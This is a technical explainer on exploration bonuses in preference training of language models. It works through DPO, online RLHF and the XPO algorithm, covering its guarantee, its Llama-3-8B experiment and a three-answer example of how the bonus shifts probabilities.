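# Exploration bonuses from base-model likelihood in RLHF

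## Training a language model on preferences, and why good answers can go unsampled

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. The model writes the answers itself, so it learns only about answers it writes. An exploration bonus is an extra term in the training objective, meant to make the model write answers it would otherwise seldom produce. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several such bonuses. Some use only the likelihoods that language models compute anyway, and others estimate how often similar answers have already appeared in training. Determining whether a bonus favours good but rarely sampled answers takes both experiments and algebra, and the algebra starts from a few formulas of ordinary preference training.

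### Policies, likelihoods and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, and repeats. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole response y, called its likelihood and written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here, the policy π is the language model being trained, and its actions are responses.

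The likelihood of a whole response is very small. A hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each have a likelihood of about 0.00003, although none of them is surprising. A hundred tokens with probability 0.00001 each, roughly as in gibberish, have a likelihood of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Researchers therefore work with natural logarithms, which are about −10.5 and −1,151 in these two cases.

Training starts from a fixed base model, π_ref, which developers have usually fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The policy begins as a copy of it. In the standard procedure, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the base model writes two responses to each prompt and human labellers mark the one they prefer. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that people find comparisons easier than absolute scores, and calls whatever supplies the labels a preference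 oracle. In most experiments the oracle is another model, because human labels are expensive. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), for instance, simulated human choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

To get from comparisons to a numerical reward r(x,y), most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

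Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction. Dong and colleagues concede that human preferences may well be more complicated than this, but the assumption lets researchers fit a reward model by choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable.

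### The KL-regularised objective

The policy should earn high reward without drifting too far from the base model. The usual objective to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy departs from the base model. The coefficient β sets the price of departing. Without the penalty the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was trained.

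This objective has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into J turns the objective, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Nothing in Z depends on the policy, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π* itself. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

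Suppose the base model gives probability 0.001 to an excellent answer with reward 1 and 0.999 to a mediocre one with reward 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the excellent answer a probability of about 0.0027. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(r/β) for that answer is about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 0.96. *SAGE* (2026) correctly stresses that the update multiplies the base model's probability, so a rare correct answer gains only in proportion to where it started. At small β, however, the multiplier can be large enough to outweigh a low starting probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise treats the target distribution as depending jointly on the reward, base model, type of penalty and penalty strength, and finds that weak penalties tend to concentrate it. These results assume that the answer's high reward has been discovered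 during training.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids the sum. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the Z terms cancel. Put the trained policy π in the place of π*, write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, and the negative log-probability of the labels becomes

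L_DPO = −Σ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

summed over the preference pairs. Minimising this loss trains the policy directly, with no separate reward model. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implied reward: with β = 0.1, a response whose likelihood has risen tenfold since the start of training has an implied reward of 0.23.

A step of gradient descent on the loss raises the likelihood of y_w and lowers that of y_l. The step is larger the more strongly the implied reward favours y_l over y_w. A response that appears in no pair contributes nothing to the loss. Its probability still changes, because the network generalises from the responses it was trained on and because probabilities must add up to one, but the change isn't based on any label for that response.

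### One round of online RLHF

Offline training uses a set of pairs collected beforehand. The difficulty is that the policy soon writes text unlike anything in the set. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early RLHF work in which the average ratio of policy likelihood to base-model likelihood exceeded exp(25). Online RLHF keeps collecting labels as the policy changes. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, set out a round as follows:

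1. Fit a reward model to all the preference pairs gathered so far.
2. Update the policy to maximise that reward minus the KL penalty.
3. Draw new prompts, let the updated policy write pairs of responses, have the oracle label them, and add them to the data.

With DPO the reward model is implicit and the first two steps merge into one.

Dong and colleagues published a recipe for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on preferences. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, half of them at a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. A reward model ranks the eight, and the best and worst form the new pair. They ran three iterations of 20,000 prompts each with β = 0.1. They tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed opponent. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for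 the judge's bias toward long answers, was 10.2% before preference training, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after the online version. The online version has no exploration bonus in its objective, so it is a strong baseline for any method that adds one.

### What sampling misses

Take again the excellent answer with probability 0.001. The chance that eight independent draws all miss it is 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. An even chance of seeing it once takes about 690 draws, and at a probability of one in a million it takes about 690,000. (Given how small the likelihood of any exact wording is, "answer" here has to mean a kind of answer, such as one approach to a problem, in all its wordings.)

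A sampled answer must also reach the oracle to receive a label. In the plain online variant that Asghari and colleagues tested, the policy writes sixteen responses and the oracle compares two of them picked at random. The rare answer therefore has a 0.2% chance of being labeled, the same as if the policy had written only two responses. Under the recipe of Dong and colleagues, the answer must appear among the eight responses, and the reward model must then rank it first or last. A good answer of an unfamiliar kind is discarded if the reward model gives it a middling score.

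*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses methods that fit a policy to a weighted store of the base model's own samples. If the good answer has probability p, all N samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and then no choice of weights can give it any probability. DPO is less strictly limited to the answers sampled, because the network generalises. A rare approach that suits many prompts also has more chances to be sampled. With eight draws for each of 20,000 prompts, an approach with probability 0.001 should appear for about 160 prompts, and the policy can apply what it learns from these to the rest. If the probability is one in a million, the expected number is 0.16. The sampling problem is therefore serious for answers that are very rare or specific to one prompt, but mild for uncommon approaches that suit many prompts.

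In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) use the term "passive exploration" for relying on the policy's own randomness to produce new responses, and they prove that it can fail when the base model rarely produces the best response. Raising the temperature or drawing more samples makes sampling that response somewhat more likely, but the samples still come from the policy, and the objective does not reward novelty.

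### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

A standard remedy in reinforcement learning theory is optimism, which means acting as if the rewards are as high as the data still allow.

In a simple example, a learner chooses between two options and directly observes a noisy reward each time. It has tried option A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B 4 times, with an average of 0.5. A learner that follows the averages will always pick A. An optimistic learner adds to each average a margin that shrinks with the number of tries n, say 1/√n. A then scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and B scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the learner tries B. If B's true reward is 0.5, its score falls below 0.7 after about 25 tries, and the learner returns to A having lost little reward. If B's true reward is 0.8, its average rises and the learner has found the better option. Xie and colleagues give this as the general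 argument for optimism, since an optimistic estimate either leads to high reward or yields information that corrects it.

The sum of average and margin is an upper confidence bound. Computing it for two options takes a few lines of code, but a language model can produce too many responses to count, so the margin has to come from a model of how responses resemble one another. When the reward is a linear function of d known features, the margin can be calculated using a d × d matrix built from the features of past data. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) extended this method to neural networks. Its features are the gradient of the network's output with respect to all p parameters, which makes the matrix p × p. Even for a two-layer network, the full matrix took too much computation on real datasets, so they kept only its diagonal. For a model with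 9 billion parameters, the full matrix would have about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries.

Using only the network's last layer as features makes the matrix smaller, as *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023) describes. In a language model, the matrix then has a few thousand rows, but the margin is computed as if the features were fixed, even though training keeps changing them. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that standard ways to construct confidence intervals are intractable for policies of this kind, and Li and colleagues say that most explicit uncertainty estimates require too much computation at the scale of language models.

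That is surely right for exact intervals, but too pessimistic for approximations. Asghari and colleagues attached an ensemble of small output networks to a 9-billion-parameter reward model and used the ensemble's uncertainty estimates to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their system matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Part of that gain comes not from exploration but from updating the reward model and the policy continuously, and from a small change to the training signal that keeps the policy from deteriorating.

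### Three meanings of "likelihood bonus"

A bonus computed from likelihoods is attractive because it needs no uncertainty estimate. But quite different terms can fit that description, and they do not all affect the model's training in the same direction.

It might mean a reward for responses that the base model finds likely. The KL penalty already contains one. Korbak and colleagues rewrite the whole objective as an average of r + β(log π_ref − log π), in which a high log π_ref counts as extra reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the same identity in another form: minus the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, plus its average log π_ref. Adding a further c · log π_ref to the reward changes the optimal policy to

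π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + c/β) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Setting c = β squares the base model's probabilities. An answer that was a thousand times less likely than another becomes a million times less likely, before accounting for reward. Such a term helps keep answers plausible, but it also makes rare answers even less likely to be sampled.

One family of methods called exploration bonuses lowers the policy's likelihood on samples from the base model. Xie and colleagues add κ Σ log π(ỹ|x) to the DPO loss, where each ỹ is a response written by the base model and κ is the bonus weight. Because training minimises the loss, this term pushes those likelihoods down and shifts probability to other responses, though the formula does not specify which ones.

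The other family gives a response a larger bonus the less often the learner has seen similar ones. The margin 1/√n in the two-option example is such a bonus. Long responses almost never repeat exactly, so language-model versions replace n with an estimate called a pseudo-count or measure novelty some other way. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several such bonuses tried on problems with checkable answers, including upper-confidence-bound bonuses on final answers and novelty scores computed from a model's internal representations. Rarity alone is a poor guide to quality because gibberish is also rare, so these bonuses rely on the KL penalty, or on sampling candidates from the policy, to keep novel responses plausible.

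## Exploratory Preference Optimization: lowering the policy's likelihood on the base model's samples

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) adds a single term to the DPO loss to lower the policy's likelihood on responses written by the base model. Xie and colleagues released XPO in May 2024 with a proof and a small experiment, and published a revised version at ICLR in 2025. The term is an indirect way to look for good answers, because the base model's responses are mostly plausible. The argument for it is based on the reward that DPO implies.

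### The algorithm

Training starts with the policy equal to the base model and with no data. Each of T rounds has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt x. The current policy writes a response y, and the base model writes a response ỹ.
2. Ask the oracle which response is better, and add the labelled pair to the data.
3. Take as the next policy the one that minimises

L_XPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + κ Σ log π(ỹ|x),

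where both parts run over all rounds so far. After the last round, the algorithm returns whichever of its policies has the highest value of the KL-regularised objective J, estimated on validation data.

The weight κ is positive and training minimises the sum, so the bonus pushes log π(ỹ|x) down. If the log-likelihood of a base response falls from −100 to −110, the loss drops by 10κ and the response becomes about 22,000 times less likely. The bonus applies equally to base responses that won their comparison and those that lost. When a base response wins, the DPO part raises its likelihood relative to the loser's, while the bonus pushes its likelihood down. Xie and colleagues point to concurrent work that uses the term with the opposite sign, raising these likelihoods to make offline training pessimistic, which keeps the policy near responses it has data on.

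With κ = 0, XPO differs from online DPO only in the first step, where online DPO samples both responses from the policy.

### Why the term counts as optimism

In the notation of the DPO derivation, the optimal policy satisfies

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V*(x), with V*(x) = β log Z(x).

V*(x) is the highest value the objective can reach on prompt x. The optimal policy's implied reward is the true reward, shifted by a constant for each prompt.

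Any other policy corresponds to a reward function in the same way. Write it as π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((f(x,y) − V_f(x))/β), where f is the reward function for which π would be optimal and V_f is the value it would then reach. For a response from the base model,

log π(ỹ|x) = log π_ref(ỹ|x) + (f(x,ỹ) − V_f(x))/β.

Training can't change the first term. Adding a constant to f for each prompt changes neither the policy nor any predicted preference, so we can shift f until its average over the base model's responses is zero. The bonus then equals −κV_f/β plus a constant on average, and minimising it means maximising V_f. The DPO part favours reward functions that fit the labels. Among those that fit about equally well, XPO picks the one under which the best attainable value is highest. XPO is therefore optimistic about the whole reward function at once and needs no separate margin of uncertainty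 for each response.

In the earlier example, an excellent answer has base probability 0.001 and a mediocre one has 0.999, with β = 0.1. Suppose every label so far compares one mediocre response with another. These labels fit a reward function that is zero everywhere, for which V_f = 0. They fit just as well a function that gives 1 to the rare answer and 0 to the common one, for which V_f, after the shift, is about 0.31. The bonus selects the second function. The matching policy gives the rare answer a probability of 0.96, so the next round will probably test it. If the rare answer were bad, the new labels would lower its estimated reward.

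The same reasoning applies to any rare answer that the network could make likely, good or bad, so the bonus does not indicate which answers are worth trying. Li and colleagues also prove that bonuses of this general kind can fail to be optimistic at all.

The second response comes from the base model because optimism depends on correcting wrong guesses. Suppose the policy has moved nearly all its probability to a rare answer that turns out to be poor. If both responses came from the policy, most comparisons would pair that answer with itself, and the labels would not show how it ranks against other answers. Responses from the base model give a fixed standard of comparison. Xie and colleagues report that sampling both responses from the policy can make exploration fail at small β, even when the base model covers the good answers well. Their guarantee holds for any fixed source of second responses,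 and they also describe a version that draws them from a mixture of all past policies.

### A case in which online DPO fails

Xie and colleagues motivate the bonus with Proposition 2.1, which they call the necessity of deliberate exploration. It concerns one question with two answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward ½. The base model gives A probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between only two policies, the base model and the optimal policy.

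Online DPO starts from the base model, which usually writes B twice. The implied rewards then cancel, so the DPO loss for the pair is log 2 for every policy, and training can return the base model again. The proof assumes this tie-break, which is a natural choice because such a pair also produces no gradient. The probability that a round includes A is at most 2ε. For any number of rounds up to 1/(2ε), there is at least a one-in-four chance that A never appears, and in that case the policy stays at least 1/8 below the best value of J throughout.

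In terms of β, the limit is ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.05, A has probability 0.08 and the limit is about 6 rounds. At β = 0.01, A has probability 0.0000037 and the limit is about 134,000.

The construction makes A rarer as β gets smaller. For a fixed base model, the waiting time would be about 1/(2ε) at any β, by the sampling calculation in the previous section. A small β matters because it makes very rare answers worth reaching, since concentrating on A incurs a KL penalty of up to β log(1/ε). The result also assumes β is below about 0.087 for a reward gap of ½. With larger gaps, the same argument works at larger β.

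XPO escapes immediately in this example. At β = 0.05, log π(B) is −0.09 for the base model and −7.6 for the optimal policy. When their DPO losses tie, XPO with any positive κ selects the optimal policy, which has the lower log π(B), and the next round compares A with B.

Labels are noisy, though, and with a reward gap of ½ the oracle will prefer B 38% of the time. Suppose it does so in round two. The DPO loss of the optimal policy is now 0.28 higher than that of the base model. Each B response from the base model gives the optimal policy an advantage of 7.5κ. With κ = 0.01, the two so far total only 0.15, so training returns to the base model. After two more rounds in which both responses are B, the advantage reaches 0.30, enough for the learner to try A again. The bonus grows with every uninformative round, much as the margin of a neglected option grows relative to the others in a standard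 optimistic method.

The ICLR version adds an example with K answers, only one of which earns a reward. Online DPO can then fail for K/2 rounds, where K may be as large as exp(1/(8β)). Xie and colleagues state this for any base model and place the reward on the answer to which it assigns the lowest probability. Their calculation subtracts a penalty of β log K for moving to that answer, which is correct if the answer's base probability is 1/K but too small if that probability is lower. The example is therefore safest to read as applying to base models that spread their probability evenly.

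Both examples involve a single question, so neither allows for generalisation across prompts.

### The guarantee

The main theorem bounds how far XPO's final policy can fall short of the optimum. Its first assumption, called realizability, is that the optimal policy π* belongs to the set Π of policies the network can represent. Xie and colleagues call this a minimal assumption.

They also assume bounded density ratios, meaning that for every policy in Π and every response,

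|log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))| ≤ V_max/β.

Without such a limit, the bonus would have no lower bound, because a log-likelihood can fall indefinitely. The limit also keeps gibberish unlikely. With β = 0.1 and V_max = 1, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the base model. That is enough to make an answer with probability 0.001 dominant, but a string with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ would still have a negligible chance of being sampled.

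The difficulty of exploration enters through a number called coverability:

C_cov = min over μ of max over π ∈ Π and y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

Here μ is the single distribution over responses that makes C_cov smallest. If C_cov is 10, some distribution gives every response at least a tenth of the probability that any policy in Π gives it. For a single prompt, C_cov is the sum over all responses of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives each one. If Π contains only two policies, C_cov is at most 2. If it contains a thousand policies that each put nearly all their probability on a different rare answer, C_cov is about 1,000, and a learner may have to try the answers one after another.

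Earlier analyses of online RLHF used the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which measures coverage by the base model alone. In the two-answer example at β = 0.01, that ratio is about 268,000, while C_cov is below 2.

The theorem states that, for a suitable κ and with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

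R_max is the range of the rewards, |Π| is the number of policies, and ≲ omits a constant factor. Standard arguments extend the result to infinitely many policies. Up to logarithmic factors in T, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), whereas online DPO can need a number of rounds exponential in 1/β even when C_cov is at most 2.

The factor exp(2R_max) is a drawback because it grows quickly with the reward range. Solving for the number of comparisons squares it, giving about 55 for a reward range of 1 and 485 million for a range of 5. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which large reward gaps make labels almost certain. The better response wins 99.3% of the time with a gap of 5 and 99.8% with a gap of 6, so telling the two gaps apart takes many labels. Xie and colleagues noted that all earlier guarantees of this kind had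 the same exponential dependence. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) later removed it with a different algorithm.

The bound's usefulness for a real language model depends mostly on C_cov, which Xie and colleagues don't estimate for any such model. Their general upper limits on C_cov are the number of possible responses and exp(V_max/β). If C_cov were close to exp(V_max/β), the bound would again depend exponentially on 1/β. They expect C_cov to be much smaller when the policies in Π resemble one another, which is plausible for a network that generalises, but nobody can determine its value directly from a trained model.

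### How the proof works

The proof starts from an exact formula for the shortfall of any policy. Let Δ(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y), the implied reward minus the true one. Then, averaging over prompts,

J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_ref[log π − log π*] + (E_π[Δ] − E_ref[Δ]),

where E_ref is an average over the base model's responses and E_π an average over the policy's. To derive it, note that J(π) is −E_π[Δ] by definition. For the optimal policy, r − β log(π*/π_ref) equals V* on every response, so J(π*) can be computed as an average over any distribution, including the base model's. Subtracting one from the other, then adding and subtracting β · E_ref[log π], gives the formula.

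The first term explains the form of the bonus. This term is positive when the policy gives the base model's responses more probability than the optimal policy does, and the bonus reduces it by lowering that probability. The bracket measures errors in the implied reward, and the DPO loss reduces those errors.

If the policy is still the base model, the bracket is zero because both averages are over the same responses. In the example with probabilities 0.001 and 0.999 and β = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.31, all of it in the first term. A learner that checks its implied rewards only on typical responses would find little error in them.

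The rest of the proof controls the sum of these shortfalls over all rounds:

1. The bracket concerns the current policy's responses, but the DPO loss measures errors on pairs from past rounds. Coverability links the two. A response that past policies hardly ever produced can surprise the learner only a limited number of times before it becomes part of the data, and the total over T rounds grows roughly as C_cov · log T.
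2. The optimal policy is itself a candidate in every round. Since XPO picks the minimiser, its choice must have a combined loss no higher than that of π*. This limits the first term and the error on past data together.
3. Standard concentration inequalities turn averages over the sampled data into averages over the underlying distributions.
4. What remains is a cost proportional to κ · C_cov/β and another proportional to β · log|Π|/(κT), again leaving out logarithms of T. The κ that balances them yields the square root in the theorem.

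The second step needs the global minimum of the loss, which gradient descent doesn't generally guarantee. This is a problem even for a model whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters before normalisation. For such a model, the DPO loss is convex because the normalising constants cancel, so any local minimum is global. But the log-likelihood in the bonus is concave, and minimising a concave function can leave several local minima. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the problem non-convex, and expect it to become harder as β approaches zero, which is where they most want exploration. The combined loss is convex when β is at or above roughly R_max. The objective is differentiable and simple to implement, as they say, but the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will solve it.

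### Guarantees without a bonus

Later work has weakened the case that deliberate exploration is necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that fits a preference or reward model to the labels, adopts the optimal policy for that model, and compares each of its responses with one from the base model. XPO uses the same sampling scheme but adds an exploration bonus. The paper proves that the learner's regret, meaning its total shortfall over T rounds, grows only as log T, while XPO's bound on the average error allows a total that grows as √T.

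The proof uses the fact that, for rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal policy's probability for any response differs from the base model's by at most a factor of exp(1/β). The base model therefore eventually samples every relevant answer. But the same factor multiplies the regret bound that Wu and colleagues state for general preferences. It is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and 2.7 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01, so their result is compatible with online DPO failing at small β. In the two-answer example, their learner would also have to wait until the base model samples A, so taking the second response from the base model cannot replace the bonus there.

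Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtains a still stronger result with a different criterion, which considers only whether the learned reward ranks the truly best response first and ignores how much probability the policy gives to the others. By this measure, the total loss of training without a bonus, including online DPO, stays below a constant however long training continues. Kang assumes that every reward function the learner considers has a unique best response, which scores higher than every other response by at least a fixed amount. The flat reward function implied by the base model in the two-answer example violates this assumption.

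A constant can still be large, because a learner without a bonus has to wait until it happens to sample the best response. These results suggest that the bonus is unnecessary when β is moderate or the base model covers good answers reasonably well, but they don't settle the case XPO was designed for.

### The Llama-3-8B experiment

Xie and colleagues tested XPO with the three-round recipe of Dong and colleagues, keeping its base model, prompts and preference model but generating two responses per prompt instead of eight. The baseline was iterative DPO, the version of online DPO that collects a large batch of pairs per round, with the same setup and κ = 0.

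The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, the score on Arena-Hard (a similar test with harder prompts), and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Xie and colleagues computed all the figures themselves.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
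| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Dong and colleagues' final model | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO finished 2.0 points ahead of iterative DPO on AlpacaEval and 2.3 points ahead on Arena-Hard. It was slightly behind after round one and ahead after round two, as one would expect if exploration hurts performance at first and later improves it by producing better data. However, both final differences are smaller than the 3 to 4 points by which Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on these chat benchmarks can move when only the random seed changes, and they did not repeat the comparison.

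Dong and colleagues' model used four times as many responses as XPO. It beat XPO by 2.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost by 4.1 on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues call the performance comparable and take this as a sign that XPO needs less data. But the preference model in the larger recipe chooses among more candidates, so the two runs also differ in how they select pairs.

The other results are mixed. XPO's final model beat iterative DPO on all five academic benchmarks in the main results, with by far the largest gain on GSM8K, where iterative DPO had lost accuracy after its first round. It did worse on four further benchmarks in the appendix, including TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, where it scored 59.7 against 61.8. Averaged over all nine benchmarks, XPO scored 59.6 and iterative DPO scored 59.5.

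The experiment also departs from the algorithm in the theorem. According to the appendix, both responses in each pair came from the current policy, an arrangement Xie and colleagues warn about at small β. They computed the bonus on these same responses. In round one the policy is still the base model, so the experiment matches the algorithm on this point. In round two the bonus lowered the likelihood of the policy's own recent responses rather than the base model's. In round three κ was zero, so any lead the bonus gave the final model had to come from the earlier rounds and the responses they led to.

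The value of κ was only 0.00001 in round one and half that in round two. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss initially pushes up the log-likelihood of each preferred response with a strength of 0.05, which is 5,000 times the round-one κ. The bonus may still matter, because DPO pushes the likelihoods of the two responses in a pair in opposite directions and does little to fix their overall level. But Xie and colleagues report no other positive value of κ and no measure of whether the responses became more diverse. For stability, they also capped the log-ratio between the policy and the base model at 500 in either direction when computing the bonus. This corresponds to V_max = 50 at β = 0.1. As a limit on the policy, it would allow some responses to become 10²¹⁷ times as likely as under the base model.

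The ICLR version describes the paper's focus as purely theoretical and contains no experiments, so it doesn't repeat the Llama run or add seeds, but it adds a guarantee for training in large batches, as practical recipes do. With K pairs per round, the error bound has one term that shrinks as the total number of pairs, KT, grows and another, V_max · C_cov/T, that shrinks only as the number of rounds, T, grows. With three rounds, the second term is at least V_max/3, ignoring constants, so the bound is too weak to explain the results above. The guarantee also requires the second response in each pair to come from a fixed source, which the experiment didn't have.

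XPO is available in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. Hugging Face's documentation, *XPO Trainer*, still lists the method as experimental and gives the default κ as 0.00001. The trainer generates and scores completions from both the policy and the base model, which is closer to the published algorithm than the Llama-3-8B experiment was.

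## What the bonus does to the probabilities of three answers

XPO's bonus lowers the likelihood of the base model's responses, so the total probability of other answers must rise. An example with three answers shows when the plausible but rarely sampled ones gain this probability. The calculation uses XPO's formula but is not a result from the XPO paper.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The base model gives probability 0.90 to a common answer, 0.099 to an uncommon but sensible one, and 0.001 to a nearly nonsensical one. The policy starts as a copy of the base model. Each answer j has a number z_j, called its logit, and the policy uses a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities, so the probability π_j of answer j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all three answers. Training can change each logit separately.

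### One response from the base model

When the base model writes answer i, the bonus adds κ log π_i to the loss. The derivative of this term is κ(1 − π_i) with respect to z_i and −κπ_j with respect to any other logit z_j. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a small step with the learning rate set to 1 changes the logits by

Δz_i = −κ(1 − π_i), and Δz_j = +κπ_j for every other answer j.

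If the base model generates the common answer, that answer's logit falls by 0.1κ. The uncommon answer's logit rises by 0.099κ and the nonsensical answer's by 0.001κ. The common answer loses 0.0178κ of probability, 99.5% of which goes to the uncommon answer.

The table shows how much one such step changes each answer's log-likelihood, in multiples of κ. This change equals the change in the answer's logit minus the average change in logit under the policy.

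| Base model writes | Common | Uncommon | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer (90% of the time) | −0.020 | +0.179 | +0.081 |
| Uncommon answer (9.9%) | +0.179 | −1.622 | −0.720 |
| Nonsensical answer (0.1%) | +0.081 | −0.720 | −1.818 |

In the top row, the uncommon answer gains fastest, which fits the intuition behind the bonus. The middle row shows the opposite, because when the base model writes the uncommon answer, the bonus pushes it down nine times as hard as a common response pushes it up. The nonsensical answer also becomes less likely, even though its logit rises slightly, because the common answer's logit rises much more.

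Pushing down one answer moves probability toward whichever other answer is already most likely, especially when the answer pushed down is itself unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that it appears even in simple logistic regression, so it comes from the softmax and not from anything peculiar to large networks.

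The same rule applies to individual tokens, because the log-likelihood of a response is the sum of its token log-probabilities. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows, for training on problems with checkable answers, that when an update penalises a token, the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities. In that setting the push is also multiplied by the penalised token's probability, so it fades as the token becomes unlikely. XPO's bonus has no such factor, and its push on the sampled answer grows toward the full κ as that answer's probability approaches zero.

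"Plausible" here means only "probable under the current policy". An excellent answer with probability 0.001 would get the same push as the nonsensical one, which is less than 0.5% of the probability freed when a common response becomes less likely. *ExPO* (2025) similarly concludes that training that only lowers the probability of answers is ineffective unless the model already gives correct outputs high probability.

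### The average push

Over many base responses, answer j is the one sampled a fraction π_ref,j of the time. Its average change in logit is therefore

−κπ_ref,j(1 − π_j) + κ(1 − π_ref,j)π_j = κ(π_j − π_ref,j).

At the start of training, the policy equals the base model, so the average push is zero for all three answers. The base model produces the uncommon answer just often enough to cancel that answer's gains from common responses.

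The bonus rewards lowering the average of log π over base responses. This average is at its maximum when the policy equals the base model, which is where training starts, so the bonus initially has zero gradient. Something else has to move the policy first, and the bonus then pushes it further in the same direction. In XPO, the preference labels provide that first movement. A comparison between the common and uncommon answers initially raises the winner's logit by β/2 and lowers the loser's by the same amount.

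Suppose the labels have gone against the common answer and lowered its logit by 0.81. The policy is then (0.80, 0.198, 0.002). If they have favoured the common answer instead, it might be (0.95, 0.049, 0.001). The bonus has opposite effects on these two policies, again in multiples of κ:

| Policy | Average change in | Common | Uncommon | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.198, 0.002) | logit | −0.100 | +0.099 | +0.001 |
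| | log-likelihood | −0.040 | +0.159 | +0.061 |
| (0.95, 0.049, 0.001) | logit | +0.050 | −0.050 | 0 |
| | log-likelihood | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.045 |

When the common, uncommon and nonsensical answers have probabilities (0.80, 0.198, 0.002), the bonus works as its designers hoped. The uncommon and nonsensical answers have both doubled in probability since the start, but the bonus's push on the uncommon answer's logit is 99 times as large as its push on the nonsensical one's. At (0.95, 0.049, 0.001), the bonus makes the common answer more likely and the uncommon one even rarer.

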